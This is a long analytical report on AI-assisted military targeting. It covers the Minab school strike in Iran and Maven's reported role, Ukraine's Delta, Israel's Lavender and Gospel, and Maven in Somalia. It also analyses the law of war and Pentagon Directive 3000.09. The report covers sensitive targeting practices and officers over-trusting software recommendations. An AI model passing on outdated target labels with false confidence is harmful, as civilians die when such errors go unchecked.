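In the weeks before the attack, the military added hundreds of locations to its lists of potential targets, according to a Washington Post report cited in Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*. Staff therefore had many new files to examine as well as the old ones.

The most serious allegation so far came in July, when CNN reported, citing three sources, that senior commanders had bypassed alerts in the Pentagon's software for developing targets that intelligence on targets in Iran was years old. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) describes the alerts as repeated warnings to verify the intelligence again. In Cohen's follow-up for CNN, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, two of the sources said that the reason was "expediency", in a rush to supply targets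 for the start of the war, and that bypassing the alerts contributed directly to the strike on the school.

If this is true, people with the power to stop the strike received a relevant warning. But the warning was about age and didn't identify the building as a school. If hundreds of other targets had the same alert, it wouldn't have made this one stand out.

Checking them all would have been a lot of work, though perhaps not an impossible amount. Suppose every one of the roughly 1,000 targets struck on the first day had an alert, and an analyst needed half an hour to study a recent image of each and search for the address online. That makes

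1,000 × 0.5 = 500 hours,

or two ten-hour days for 25 analysts. Two intelligence agencies have dozens of analysts at the regional commands, perhaps hundreds, and 25 senators pointed out in a letter published by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026) that the administration had spent weeks planning the war. A full review of each target would take far longer than half an hour, and The New Arab reports that analysts couldn't update everything in time. For a painted sports field and a school website, half an hour might well have been enough.

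Commanders could also have postponed the doubtful targets, because the first day's list was about three times as long as the average number of targets struck per day over the first 38 days. US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in that period, or about 342 a day, according to a White House total cited by Klare.

### Checks that used the same label

Several people should have looked at the target again before the launch. Albergotti's sources say that human reviewers check planned targets in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they see something odd, they normally request a software comparison of old and new images of the site. It is unclear whether anyone requested one in this case.

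US doctrine also has an optional step called *target vetting*, in which analysts check the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping this step for the first strikes of a new campaign would be unthinkable. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but The Decoder reports that nobody has established whether that review included vetting.

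The military could have carried out other checks correctly and still missed the school. Just Security points out that a military lawyer who reads that a building belongs to a naval base will conclude that attacking it is lawful. The collateral damage estimate could also have missed the children, because it covers a target's surroundings and they were inside the target. Specialists in civilian harm might have questioned whether the building belonged to the base, but Bloomberg reported that none of them assessed the site, and linked this to the staff cuts and to decisions about the team's role.

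### People, software, or people trusting software

In an article of 18 March, Albergotti blames people rather than AI. Former officers and others familiar with parts of the campaign told Albergotti that the military mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets, whereas the Minab base was a fixed site on a list that people had built up over decades. Officials who spoke to The New York Times a week earlier also thought new technology was an unlikely cause. Albergotti adds that AI would probably not have made this error, because a closer look at the imagery or a simple internet search could have revealed the school.

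In September, Bloomberg reported a larger role for the software, citing people involved in the internal review. According to EconoTimes's summary of that report, military records still listed the site as a Guards facility, the Maven Smart System recommended attacking it on the first day, and some Central Command staff trusted the system's recommendations too much. Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered or carried out the attack. David Petraeus, a retired general, has said he believes a person made the final decision, but this was his own assessment, and the inquiry may reveal more.

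Despite their contrasting headlines, both accounts agree that the false information came from people and was years old when Maven received it. Bloomberg's sources add that the software then passed it on in a form that some officers trusted too much. If Maven selected the building because the database listed it as a naval facility, its recommendation repeated the old label and added no new evidence. Just Security warns that software can give such an error "a false aura of analytical confidence".

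The same mistake can happen without AI. In 1999, during the Kosovo war, US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The CIA had relied on old maps and mistaken the building for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners assumed the CIA had verified the site. In the Minab strike, some officers may have assumed that Maven or the DIA had verified the target.

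The reported alerts make it harder to describe Minab as a simple case of automation bias. If both CNN's and Bloomberg's sources are right, commanders accepted the software's list of targets but disregarded its warnings about their age. A deadline would explain this selective trust better than a general faith in computers would.

The role of Claude, the Anthropic language model then in Maven, is also disputed. The Decoder says Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times says Claude doesn't directly create targets but helps other software identify points of interest. No public account traces the choice of the school to Claude.

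### The unpublished inquiry

After a preliminary assessment found the United States at fault, the military opened a formal investigation in March, as WYSU (2026) reported. A general from outside Central Command led it and submitted a report in April. Central Command then kept the report for further review because, an official told Cohen, the failures went back years and involved many layers of possible mistakes.

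Cohen's other sources were more critical. The *assess* step normally has three stages, and the DIA almost always does the third, a study of all the available intelligence on what happened. Nobody had ordered that study by early July. The official replied that the independent inquiry was meant to replace it, while a source said the two could have run at the same time. Central Command had also let only a handful of officers see what investigators learned from interviews, while other commanders were still choosing targets in Iran and could have used the information.

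The 25 senators, all Democrats or their allies, wanted the full report by 20 July. Trump told Fox News that month that it was "possible" that old intelligence or a US mistake was to blame, but he doubted that there could ever be a conclusive report. In October Representative Jason Crow asked Hegseth for a publication date, and Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to wait until after the November elections. After the Kabul drone strike of 2021, the Pentagon took responsibility and gave details in less than a month.

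### Negligence or a war crime

Just Security distinguishes two breaches of the law. The first is a breach of the rule of distinction, because the building was civilian whatever the attackers believed. The United States, however, considers a reasonable, good-faith belief that a target is military to be sufficient. The second is a breach of the duty to do everything feasible to verify a target. It is hard to argue that a check wasn't feasible when the target was a fixed building, planners had time and ordinary satellite pictures showed a school.

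A breach of the law of war is not automatically a war crime. Under Just Security's reading of the Rome Statute, which established the International Criminal Court, a conviction would require intent and knowledge, and nobody in the targeting chain appears to have known that the building was a school. The United States also isn't a party to the treaty. According to Just Security, a US court-martial for dereliction of duty is more realistic, because prosecutors would only need to show that a particular service member had a duty to check and culpably failed to do so.

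The UN's fact-finding mission on Iran went further in a report released on 17 September. It found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed a war crime. That standard is much lower than the one a criminal court would apply. News accounts differ on which crime the mission found. Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, quotes a finding of "launching an indiscriminate attack", while EconoTimes quotes "making a civilian object the object of an attack". According to Shalev, the mission had written to the US government three times and received no answer.

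Anzalone also writes that the mission found that US forces had intentionally targeted the school building. The mission rejected the idea that a missile meant for the base had hit the school by accident, which fits the US inquiry's preliminary finding that planners had chosen the building's coordinates. Intentionally targeting the building does not mean that US forces knew it was full of children. Reuters' *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026) reports that the investigators considered US forces reckless, which would mean that they took an unjustified risk of hitting civilians.

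The legal disagreement is therefore mostly about whether recklessness is enough for a war crime. Just Security bases its argument on the preliminary findings and accepts that a commander's position would be worse if there had been a specific warning that the label was wrong. The alerts CNN described were less specific, but a commander who knew the information was years old and approved the strike anyway would still be harder to defend than one who had no reason to doubt it.

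### What Central Command changed

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to Maven, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which draws on Bloomberg's reporting. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts decide whether a building is civilian. The command has added more publicly available information and tightened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

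The public information is probably the most useful addition because a school's website doesn't depend on MIDB and can contradict a wrong entry there. But Maven can't correct the official database. The agencies that maintain it are still responsible for the entry, and if nobody corrects the entry, the old label could return in the next list.

The new checks also produce more warnings, but the reported problem at Minab was that commanders bypassed the warnings they already had. If most of the new warnings are false alarms, officers may stop looking at them closely. A stricter rule would keep a flagged building off the strike list until a named analyst had checked it against a recent image. The published accounts of the changes don't mention such a rule.

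### Where a person could have stopped the strike

| Step | Person | What they needed to know |
|---|---|---|
| Find and fix | Staff who maintained the target database | That a colleague had recorded a school in another system in 2019 |
| Fix | Later reviewers of the site | What the building had looked like before the fence went up |
| Target | Officers who prepared the coordinates | What a recent image or an internet search would show |
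| Target | Military lawyer | That the word "military" came from an entry about ten years out of date |
| Target | Commander who approved the strike | That the alert about old intelligence applied to this building |
| Engage | Ship's crew | That there were children inside |

The launch crew had the least chance of noticing the school, because sailors who fire a Tomahawk normally have coordinates and no view of the target. The missile flies at about 880 kilometres an hour, so one fired from 600 kilometres away takes about 40 minutes to arrive. If there really was a gap between the missiles, someone watching live video might have diverted the later ones, but there is no public evidence that anyone was watching.

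The database staff and the reviewers had years to catch the error, but they needed a fact from another system or a comparison that nobody had asked them to make. The commander needed only an alert that the file was old to justify delaying the strike for a day while an analyst checked the building. Unlike a missile launcher, the building could not move in the meantime.

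## What use in Ukraine, Gaza and Somalia shows

The strike in Minab shows how one wrong label can pass every check, but one strike can't show whether targeting software makes such mistakes more or less common. Armed forces have used this kind of software for longer in Ukraine, Gaza and Somalia. Ukraine publishes a lot about how its software works but hardly anything about its mistakes. In Gaza, Israeli intelligence officers have described how little they checked, but the Israeli army disputes their account. In Somalia, monitors have counted civilian deaths strike by strike, but the US military keeps secret which strikes involved software.

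### Ukraine: from a drone's camera to a gun crew

Ukraine's forces share targets through Delta, which began as a digital map that volunteers made for soldiers in the Donbas. The defence ministry took it over in 2023, according to CSIS's *Does Ukraine Already Have Functional CJADC2 Technology?* Janes reported that the minister announced a decree in August 2025 extending Delta to every level of the armed forces.

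*Ukraine's Most Potent Weapon* (Méheut and Konovalova, 2026) describes an attack run from an underground command post. Coloured frames on the drone video marked Russian equipment in green, Ukrainian forces in blue, and objects in orange where it was hard to tell friend from enemy. A red frame then appeared around a Russian soldier running along a line of trees. A duty officer logged the coordinates, which put a marker on the map that all nearby units share. Within minutes, three attack drones were in the air. The first missed, so the officer sent the location and a video of the attack to drone teams in two other units.

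The orange frame shows the officer that there is doubt, which a plain map symbol would hide. But none of the four colours marks civilians. A camera can show that somebody is running, but whose side they are on may have to be inferred largely from their location. That works fairly well on parts of the front that civilians have left, but the same red frame would be much weaker evidence in a village where some have stayed.

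Delta also takes in satellite images, radio intercepts, acoustic sensor data and messages that civilians send through a chatbot. Each object on the map comes with an image and details of its source, so a user can contact whoever reported it. This may be Delta's most useful feature for human judgement, because an officer with doubts about a lorry can ask the person who saw it. Few objects can get that much attention, though. According to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *The DELTA combat system records more than 6,600 enemy targets hit*, troops add more than 8 million objects a month, or about three every second.

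Target data reaches the weapons by several routes. Drone teams read it off the shared map. Many artillery units use another program, Kropyva, which exchanged data with Delta but was not fully integrated with it in late 2024. Delta can also pass data to TOPAZ, the Polish fire-control system in Ukraine's Krab howitzers. At a NATO exercise in Portugal in September 2024, the Ukrainian navy used Delta to coordinate more than 50 uncrewed vehicles in the air, on land, on the sea surface and under water. Ukraine's Sea Baby attack boats now carry six to eight small attack drones. Livingstone's account of the boats doesn't mention Delta, so the exercise is better evidence of what Delta can connect than of how these boats get their targets.

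### Faster decisions and fewer readers

A battalion chief of staff told Méheut and Konovalova that at least 20 minutes used to pass between a unit's report of an enemy position and the first artillery rounds, and that it now takes three to five. Euromaidan Press' *8th Corps pioneers “Uber” for strikes* (2026) reports that Ukraine's 8th Corps spent two months testing a Delta module called Target Hub, which lists the units able to hit a target as soon as someone enters it. The corps says that a decision, which sometimes took up to three days, now takes minutes.

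Both figures come from the units themselves. The first measures how fast gunners respond to a report, while the second includes the time spent writing target reports and waiting for superiors to approve them. Much of that wait was probably wasted, but a report that went up the chain of command also passed several people who could object. The published description of Target Hub doesn't explain who now has that role.

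A person usually still decides on each attack, except in the few that a drone completes alone. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* says a single small attack drone has a team of three to six people, including a commander who decides whether to engage. In June 2026 troops logged 200,218 drone strikes in Delta, over 6,600 a day. That is more than six times the number of targets US forces struck on the first day of the Iran war, but far more people shared the work. If each team made one successful strike a day, that daily total would take between 20,000 and 40,000 people, each dealing with one target. A high national total therefore doesn't mean that each decision was hurried.

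### What Ukraine counts

Ukraine's best-known accuracy figure has been reported in two ways. In October 2025 Denys Shmyhal, then defence minister, gave a figure of 70 per cent for Delta's automatic detection, with an average time of 2.2 seconds. UNITED24 Media reports this as the share of individual pieces of enemy equipment that the software identifies, which would mean that it misses 30 of every 100. That share does not measure how often the software mistakes other objects, such as tractors, for military equipment. RBC-Ukraine calls the figure "recognition accuracy", which could mean that 30 of every 100 labels are wrong.

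The ministry's monthly totals cover strikes on soldiers, vehicles, weapons, shelters and drones, but have no category for civilians or for strikes on the wrong object. Delta also supports a scheme that rewards units for confirmed strikes, and the ministry's description of it includes no deduction for mistakes. The confirmation rule means someone checks the result afterwards, but the reward could make crews more willing to strike a doubtful target.

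Lyuba Shipovich, who runs the Ukrainian technology charity Dignitas, told CEPA that tools like Delta have "dramatically reduced friendly fire". She gave no numbers, but the claim is plausible because Delta's map shows where Ukrainian units are. Civilians don't report their positions to Delta, so the map can't protect them in the same way.

Other countries are adopting parts of the system. Britain is considering using data from Ukraine's recognition platform to help identify targets (Rozouvan, 2026, *UK considering using Ukraine's Avengers Labs data for target identification*). In November Germany signed a letter of intent to use and develop Delta without access to Ukraine's combat data (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, 2026, *Germany will become the first country to receive access to Ukraine’s DELTA*). Software trained on Ukrainian fields may not recognise vehicles as well elsewhere. Ukraine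 has also built a chatbot called SPECTR that uses Delta's data to answer questions, and commanders will soon test it for planning attacks.

### Gaza: a list of 37,000 people

Israel has used one program, the Gospel, to propose buildings and other places to attack, and another, Lavender, to propose people. At one stage Lavender had marked 37,000 people as potential targets because of apparent links to Hamas, according to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026).

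Most of what outsiders know about Lavender comes from six Israeli intelligence officers who spoke anonymously to the journalist Yuval Abraham. *+972 Magazine* and the Hebrew site Local Call published his investigation in April 2024. By the officers' account, Lavender compared data on most people in Gaza with data on known fighters and gave each person a score from 1 to 100. Officers set the score above which someone became a target, and raised or lowered it as the demand for targets changed. Staff checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and found about 90 per cent of them correct. The army then allowed officers to act on the list without examining the intelligence behind each name.

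One officer recalled spending 20 seconds on each target and adding only "a stamp of approval". The main check was whether the target was a man. Another program, called Where's Daddy?, alerted officers when a marked man entered his family home, and the air force often bombed him there. The officers also said that in the first weeks of the war they were allowed to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians along with one junior fighter, and sometimes more than 100 along with a senior commander.

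If the sample was representative, Lavender had wrongly marked about 3,700 of the 37,000 people. Checking a target's sex would catch only the women among them, who would be few, because a program that had learned from known fighters would mostly mark men. The officers' examples of mistakes included people who shared a fighter's name or used a phone that had once belonged to one, and the check would not catch the men among them.

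The number of names alone can't explain the 20-second reviews. At that speed, one officer could review 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour shifts. At half an hour each, the review would take 18,500 hours, which 100 analysts could finish in just over 23 shifts. Half an hour might not be enough, and the army needed its analysts for other work, but a much more careful review of the whole list would still have taken only weeks.

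### What Israel denies and what others confirmed

The Israeli military denied in April 2024 that it uses AI to identify fighters or to predict whether a person is one. It described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence sources, not a list of people its forces may attack. It said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently and officers to assess the expected civilian harm of each strike. It had earlier acknowledged the Gospel and described it as a tool whose recommendations a human analyst checks.

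The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the army mostly described its rules, while the officers described what they did over a few weeks. Officers who have permission to accept the names in a database are using it as a target list, whatever its official purpose. But the figures of 20 seconds and a 10 per cent error rate depend on anonymous witnesses, and the army has not published figures that could confirm or refute them.

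Later reporting strongly supported the claims about permitted harm. The New York Times reported in December 2024 that an order issued on 7 October 2023 let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in a strike. In earlier wars, officers could rarely risk as many as ten. The military acknowledged changing its rules after the Hamas attack and maintained that they were lawful. The newspaper also found that the army tightened the rules from November 2023, halving the number of civilians officers could endanger to hit low-ranking fighters who posed no immediate threat. A written order could therefore change the expected harm of a strike without any change to the software.

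Gaza's health ministry had counted more than 70,000 deaths by the end of 2025. Its count doesn't separate civilians from fighters, and nobody outside the Israeli military can tell which deaths came from strikes on targets suggested by the Gospel or Lavender.

### Somalia: before and after Maven

The best attempt to measure how targeting software affects civilians is a study of a much smaller campaign. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), which Airwars and The Intercept published together in November, compares US strikes in Somalia before and after the first Maven algorithms arrived at Baledogle airbase in December 2017. The table uses the study's counts as given in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026), and the deaths per strike are calculated from those counts.

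| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at least | 25 | 79 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that reportedly harmed civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Most of the extra deaths came from the larger number of strikes. Had each strike stayed as deadly as before, 153 of them would have killed

153 × 25 ÷ 64 ≈ 60 civilians.

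That accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The other 19 come from a rise in deaths per strike, which is the part that bears on accuracy but is less certain. If about 9 of the 64 earlier strikes and 31 to 33 of the 153 later ones harmed civilians, a gap in rates at least that large would arise by chance alone between a fifth and a third of the time.

Other changes came at nearly the same time. In March 2017 President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which removed a rule that forces must be nearly certain they would not harm civilians. Retired Brigadier General Donald Bolduc, who led US special operations forces in Africa until June 2017, told The Intercept (2019) that the burden of proof for targets "changed dramatically" and that the command then carried out strikes it would not have made before. The administration also let officers lower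 in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military used more private contractors.

The timing suggests that the rules affected the number of strikes more than Maven did. The Soufan Center counts 31 announced strikes in 2017, already a record, and 45 in 2018, and links the faster pace to the new rules. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Somalia* timeline lists 35 for 2017, nearly all before the software arrived. Shabibi's "before" period combines about 15 months under the strict rules with nine under the looser ones, and the "after" period falls entirely under the looser ones, so the comparison would probably show a rise even if Maven had no effect.

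It is also unclear how much anyone used the software, since the troops who received the first algorithms disconnected them. Some of the 153 strikes may have involved no algorithm. In the others, a bad model could have caused mistakes. By Kraus's account, more than half of the early detections in Somalia were wrong. The first generation of algorithms was sometimes less than 10 per cent accurate on unfamiliar ground.

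Shabibi also concludes that no evidence shows Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. This is a fair answer to people who claim those benefits, but it doesn't rule them out. Shabibi accepts that other factors contributed to the rise, and writes that it is "nigh impossible" to draw significant conclusions about AI's part because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it.

The study includes no response from the Pentagon. A Palantir spokesperson called Maven's technology critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war" but offered no figures. Palantir's current product is newer than the first algorithms used in Somalia, so the earliest results there are weak evidence about it.

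### What people saw before they fired

One strike from the "after" period shows that people can watch a target for a long time and still misidentify it. On 1 April 2018 a US strike hit a pickup near the Somali town of El Buur. Task force members had watched live footage of everyone who got into it and logged each "adult male", according to the Pulitzer Center (2023). The strike killed a woman and a child. US Africa Command denied for a year that any civilians had died, then admitted it (Airwars, 2018). No public account attributes any part of this mistake to software.

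In 2019, while US forces attacked the Syrian compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Shabibi reports that the men inside were farm workers on their way home from an olive press. Two died, and the third, Barakat, lost an arm. The US military rejected Barakat's claim of harm. The software had correctly detected a vehicle, but somebody still had to judge who was in it, with very little time.

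### The three compared

| | Ukraine | Gaza | Somalia |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the software did | Detected objects, shared targets, listed units able to strike | Proposed buildings and people, tracked people to their homes | Marked objects in drone video |
| What people checked | Video and map, with a commander deciding each attack | By officers' accounts, mainly the target's sex; by the army's, each target independently | Live video, under looser rules from 2017 |
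| Speed | 3 to 5 minutes from report to first artillery rounds | 20 seconds per name, by one officer's account | No public figure |
| Known errors | No public count of wrong strikes | About 10 per cent of names, by officers' accounts | More than half of early detections wrong, according to Kraus |
| Civilian harm | No count tied to Delta | Heavy, but not separable by software | At least 79 deaths in two years |

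The speeds in Ukraine and Gaza can't be compared directly, because the minutes given for Ukraine include the time it takes to get a gun ready, while the 20 seconds for Gaza cover only a review. The identification tasks also differ. Ukraine's software mostly looks for military equipment and soldiers near a front line. Lavender had to infer from data whether people living among civilians belonged to an armed group, which a photograph does little to show.

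### Permitted harm and accuracy

Rules about permitted harm can affect the number of civilian deaths far more than the accuracy of the software does. Consider a hypothetical 1,000 strikes, each aimed at one man. Under a strict rule, crews wait until he is away from other people, and each strike kills 0.1 bystanders on average, or 100 in total. Under a loose rule, they bomb him at home, and each strike kills three bystanders on average, or 3,000 in total. Every misidentified man is also a civilian, but these errors add at most one death per strike, or 1,000 in total.

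| Wrong man | Civilian deaths, strict rule | Civilian deaths, loose rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of strikes | 200 | 3,100 |
| 5% of strikes | 150 | 3,050 |

Halving the identification errors saves 50 lives under either rule, while replacing the loose rule with the strict one saves 2,900 at either error rate. The gap might be smaller with real numbers, but in this example even perfect identification would leave 3,000 dead under the loose rule.

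Software still affects which policies an army can carry out. Aviv Kochavi, who commanded the Israeli military until January 2023, said its analysts used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that a machine then produced 100 a day. An order to attack thousands of junior fighters at home would achieve little if staff had to find each man and watch each house themselves. In that sense, Lavender and Where's Daddy? made a permissive rule much more destructive, even if people made every harmful choice in it.

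The same tools could serve a stricter policy. For example, a crew could treat an alert that a man has reached his family home as a signal not to fire.

### What a clean test would need

A fair test of the software would compare strikes made with and without it, under the same rules and against similar targets. Investigators would first have to know which strikes used it. In February 2024 a US strike on a parked car in Iraq killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student standing nearby. A senior official had said that Maven helped to identify targets in that night's strikes. Central Command first told Airwars there was no sign that AI was used, then said it had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was among those the official meant.

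They would also need trustworthy counts of the dead. The Pentagon told Congress that its operations in Somalia had killed no civilians in 2017, while Amnesty International found at least 14 civilian deaths in five strikes since early that year, the Mail & Guardian reported. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* estimates that the whole campaign since 2007 has killed 91 to 167 civilians, while the US military confirms five deaths. With official numbers this low, almost any change in the software would seem harmless. Outside counts are also imperfect, because monitors may hear about more deaths in years when more people are looking.

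US Africa Command now shares less information about its strikes in Somalia. It had announced 91 strikes there in 2026 by early November, but it stopped sharing casualty estimates in 2025, according to *US Announces Its 91st Airstrike of the Year in Somalia* (DeCamp, 2026).

A study also needs enough strikes. It would take about 680 in each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a real rise from 1 harmful strike in 7 to 1 in 5, by the usual statistical standard. The two groups in Somalia had 64 and 153. Larger campaigns, such as the Iran war, would have enough, and Delta's mission log held over 3 million strike missions by October 2026, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Зростання в 9 разів*. The US and Ukrainian militaries could draw a random sample of strikes, establish what each target really was and publish the results without the locations.

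Even that might mislead if crews used the software mainly on the hardest targets. A safer experiment, requiring no strikes, could ask analysts to identify vehicles in recorded footage, half of it with the software's labels and half without. Their answers could be checked against what investigators had since established. This would show whether the labels help people tell a launcher from a lorry, but not whether commanders who find targets more easily order more strikes.

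## What law and military rules require of the people involved

No treaty on the conduct of war mentions targeting software. Additional Protocol I places the duty to take precautions on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", so a commander who acts on a program's recommendation has the same duties as one who acts on a sergeant's advice. The United States never ratified the protocol, but it accepts many of these rules as custom and has written its own versions into military manuals.

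### Relying on a program's recommendation

Courts judge commanders on what they knew at the time or could reasonably have found out. In the 2003 Galić case, about the siege of Sarajevo, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that nobody may attack an object unless the information available makes it reasonable to believe that the object is military.

No court has expressed this standard as a percentage, but the coast figures suggest how it might apply. After one sensor's alarm, a flagged vehicle had a 27 per cent chance of being a launcher, so it would be hard to call a belief that it was one reasonable. After a second, independent sensor agreed, the chance was 87 per cent. Many military lawyers would probably accept that as enough if there were no time for another look, but with the rocket battery ready there would be time.

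The protocol requires attackers who are in doubt to presume that a person is a civilian, and that a home or a school is not in military use. Since July 2023 the Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* has directed US commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. A program that nominates everything above a set score does not apply this presumption by itself, so someone must build it into the threshold or apply it afterwards.

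A commander's reliance on a tool is hard to defend if the commander doesn't know roughly how often it is wrong about this kind of target in this kind of terrain. The commander also needs to know how old the underlying files are, and whether anyone has checked the label against a source that doesn't share its errors. If the staff can't answer these questions, the recommendation justifies little more than a closer look. The commander doesn't need to understand how a neural network works, just as they don't need to understand how a radar computes a range.

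Lack of time is a better excuse when the enemy sets the deadline than when the attacker does. Attackers must do what is "feasible", which lawyers take to mean what is practicable in the circumstances. The enemy sets the deadline when a missile is 100 seconds from a ship. But headquarters sets its own if it decides to strike 1,000 targets in a day, and a commander would then struggle to argue that a five-minute check of a fixed building was impossible because 999 other targets were waiting.

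### Reviews of new weapons

Article 36 of the protocol requires a state that develops or acquires a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States does similar reviews under its own policy. Lawyers ask, among other things, whether troops using the weapon as intended can aim it at a particular military target and limit its effects. An attack with an approved weapon can still be unlawful. Each state reviews its own weapons, usually in secret, and no international body checks the results.

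Legal reviews of new weapons suit a shell better than recognition software. A shell behaves much the same in any country, but some of Maven's early models did far worse in the Philippines than in Afghanistan, and engineers sometimes retrained models overnight for Ukraine. Lawyers can't keep up if every retrained model counts as a new weapon, but if retraining never triggers a new review, the existing one soon describes software that is no longer in use.

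It is also disputed whether software that only proposes targets needs a review at all. The phrase "means or method of warfare" is broad enough to include such software, but a government can treat it as an office tool that helps staff read reports. Even a thorough review would miss part of the risk, because the number of people who check the software's output and the time they have may change from week to week.

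### Who answers for a wrongful strike

Suppose the vehicle the rockets hit was a lorry carrying pipes. The engineers who trained the recognition model had no pictures of such lorries and had never heard of this coast. An officer had set the score threshold months earlier. The analyst confirmed a label on a blurred picture, the commander approved a summary, and the battery's crew fired at coordinates. None of them meant to kill a lorry driver, and each can blame somebody else.

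The philosopher Robert Sparrow made the best-known version of this argument in *Killer Robots* (2007), about weapons that choose their own targets. Sparrow argued that it would be unfair to blame programmers or commanders for choices they could neither predict nor control, and that punishing a machine makes no sense. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons would be wrong because nobody would be responsible for those choices. Automated routing seems to bring the same problem to ordinary strikes by dividing one decision among many people and programs.

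The usual reply is that the chain of command is already responsible for its tools. A Pentagon official told NOTUS for *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that the people who operate AI tools and their superiors, not the software, are responsible for using those tools lawfully. Relying on a tool is also a person's decision. The argument works better for routing than for Sparrow's weapons, because with routing a named officer has approved the strike and could have refused.

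But "command responsibility" has a narrower meaning in criminal law. A superior is guilty if subordinates committed crimes that the superior knew about, or should have known about, and failed to prevent or punish. Software can't commit a crime, so if every person in the chain made an innocent mistake, there was no crime to prevent or punish, and prosecutors would have to rely on other rules.

| Kind of responsibility | Who answers | What somebody has to prove |
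|---|---|---|
| War crime | The person who ordered or carried out the attack | Intent or knowledge, or on some readings recklessness |
| Command responsibility | A superior | That a subordinate committed a crime, and that the superior knew or should have known and did nothing |
| Dereliction of duty, in US military law | Any service member | A duty the person knew of or should have known of, and a culpable failure to perform it |
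| State responsibility | The state | That its forces broke international law, even if no individual is guilty |

The argument that nobody is responsible is therefore strong only for war crimes. In the coastal case, a state could owe the driver's family compensation even though everyone acted in good faith, and a court-martial could convict an analyst who skipped a required check. Lawyers have also considered these rules the most realistic to apply to the strike on the school in Minab.

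Whether anyone enforces these laws is a separate, older problem. In 2015 a US aircraft attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. No targeting AI was involved. The military disciplined 16 service members, but none faced criminal charges. Software could make such cases harder to prosecute if investigators can't reconstruct what each person saw, or easier if it logs every file each person opened.

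### Directive 3000.09

The main US rule on human judgement is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the Department of Defense issued in November 2012 and updated in January 2023. It requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". People who authorise or operate the weapons must take appropriate care and follow the law of war, the weapons' safety rules and the rules of engagement.

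The directive doesn't define "appropriate". US diplomats told the UN talks in 2018 that no single level of judgement suits every weapon. That is reasonable, because a gun with 5 seconds to stop a missile can't wait for the kind of review that a strike on a parked lorry should get. But an officer can't fail a standard with no stated minimum. The main requirement also concerns the weapon's design, so a weapon that allows its operator to exercise judgement can meet it even if the operator never exercises any.

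The directive permits weapons that select and attack targets by themselves, provided that they pass the tests and reviews it requires. It does not ban any type of weapon, as Michael Horowitz, the official who oversaw the 2023 update, told Breaking Defense (2023). It also does not require a "human in the loop", although the official who spoke to NOTUS described it that way.

Those reviews take place before formal development and again before troops receive the weapon. In the first round, the Pentagon's senior officials for policy and for research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the project. In the second, the official for acquisition replaces the one for research. The reviewers look for evidence that the weapon will stay within the time and area its commander set and that, if it cannot, it will stop or request further instructions. In cases of urgent military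 need, the deputy defence secretary can waive the senior review but not the legal review.

Semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that a person has selected, do not need the senior review. Supervised systems that protect bases and crewed ships from sudden or massed attack, such as the Phalanx gun, are also exempt. The directive does not cover some other equipment, including mines, unarmed platforms and systems that are not weapons.

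| Item from the earlier examples | Does the directive apply? | Is a senior review needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Unarmed drone that films the vehicle | No | No |
| Software that nominates the vehicle or ranks the four units | Not if it counts as separate from the weapon | No |
| Missile that homes in on a vehicle its pilot selected | Yes | No |
| Ship's gun in automatic mode, with an operator supervising | Yes | No |
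| Armed drone that searches for a launcher by itself | Yes | Yes, unless waived |
| Sea mine in a shipping lane | No | No |

### The software outside the directive

Senior officials would therefore have to examine the armed drone that might mistake the pipe lorry for a launcher, but not the program that gives an officer the same wrong label. If the officer has a minute and a half to decide and trusts the label, the strike would kill the driver just as the drone's would.

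The line between the two is less sharp than it looks, because the directive's definitions allow a semi-autonomous weapon to include functions that find possible targets and bring them to an operator's attention. A lawyer could argue that Maven, the Link 16 message and the missile together form one such weapon. Tan (2026) complains in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means, and wants the definitions updated. But reclassifying Maven as part of a semi-autonomous weapon would achieve little by itself. The directive's testing rules would apply, but the senior review still wouldn't, because a person selects each target.

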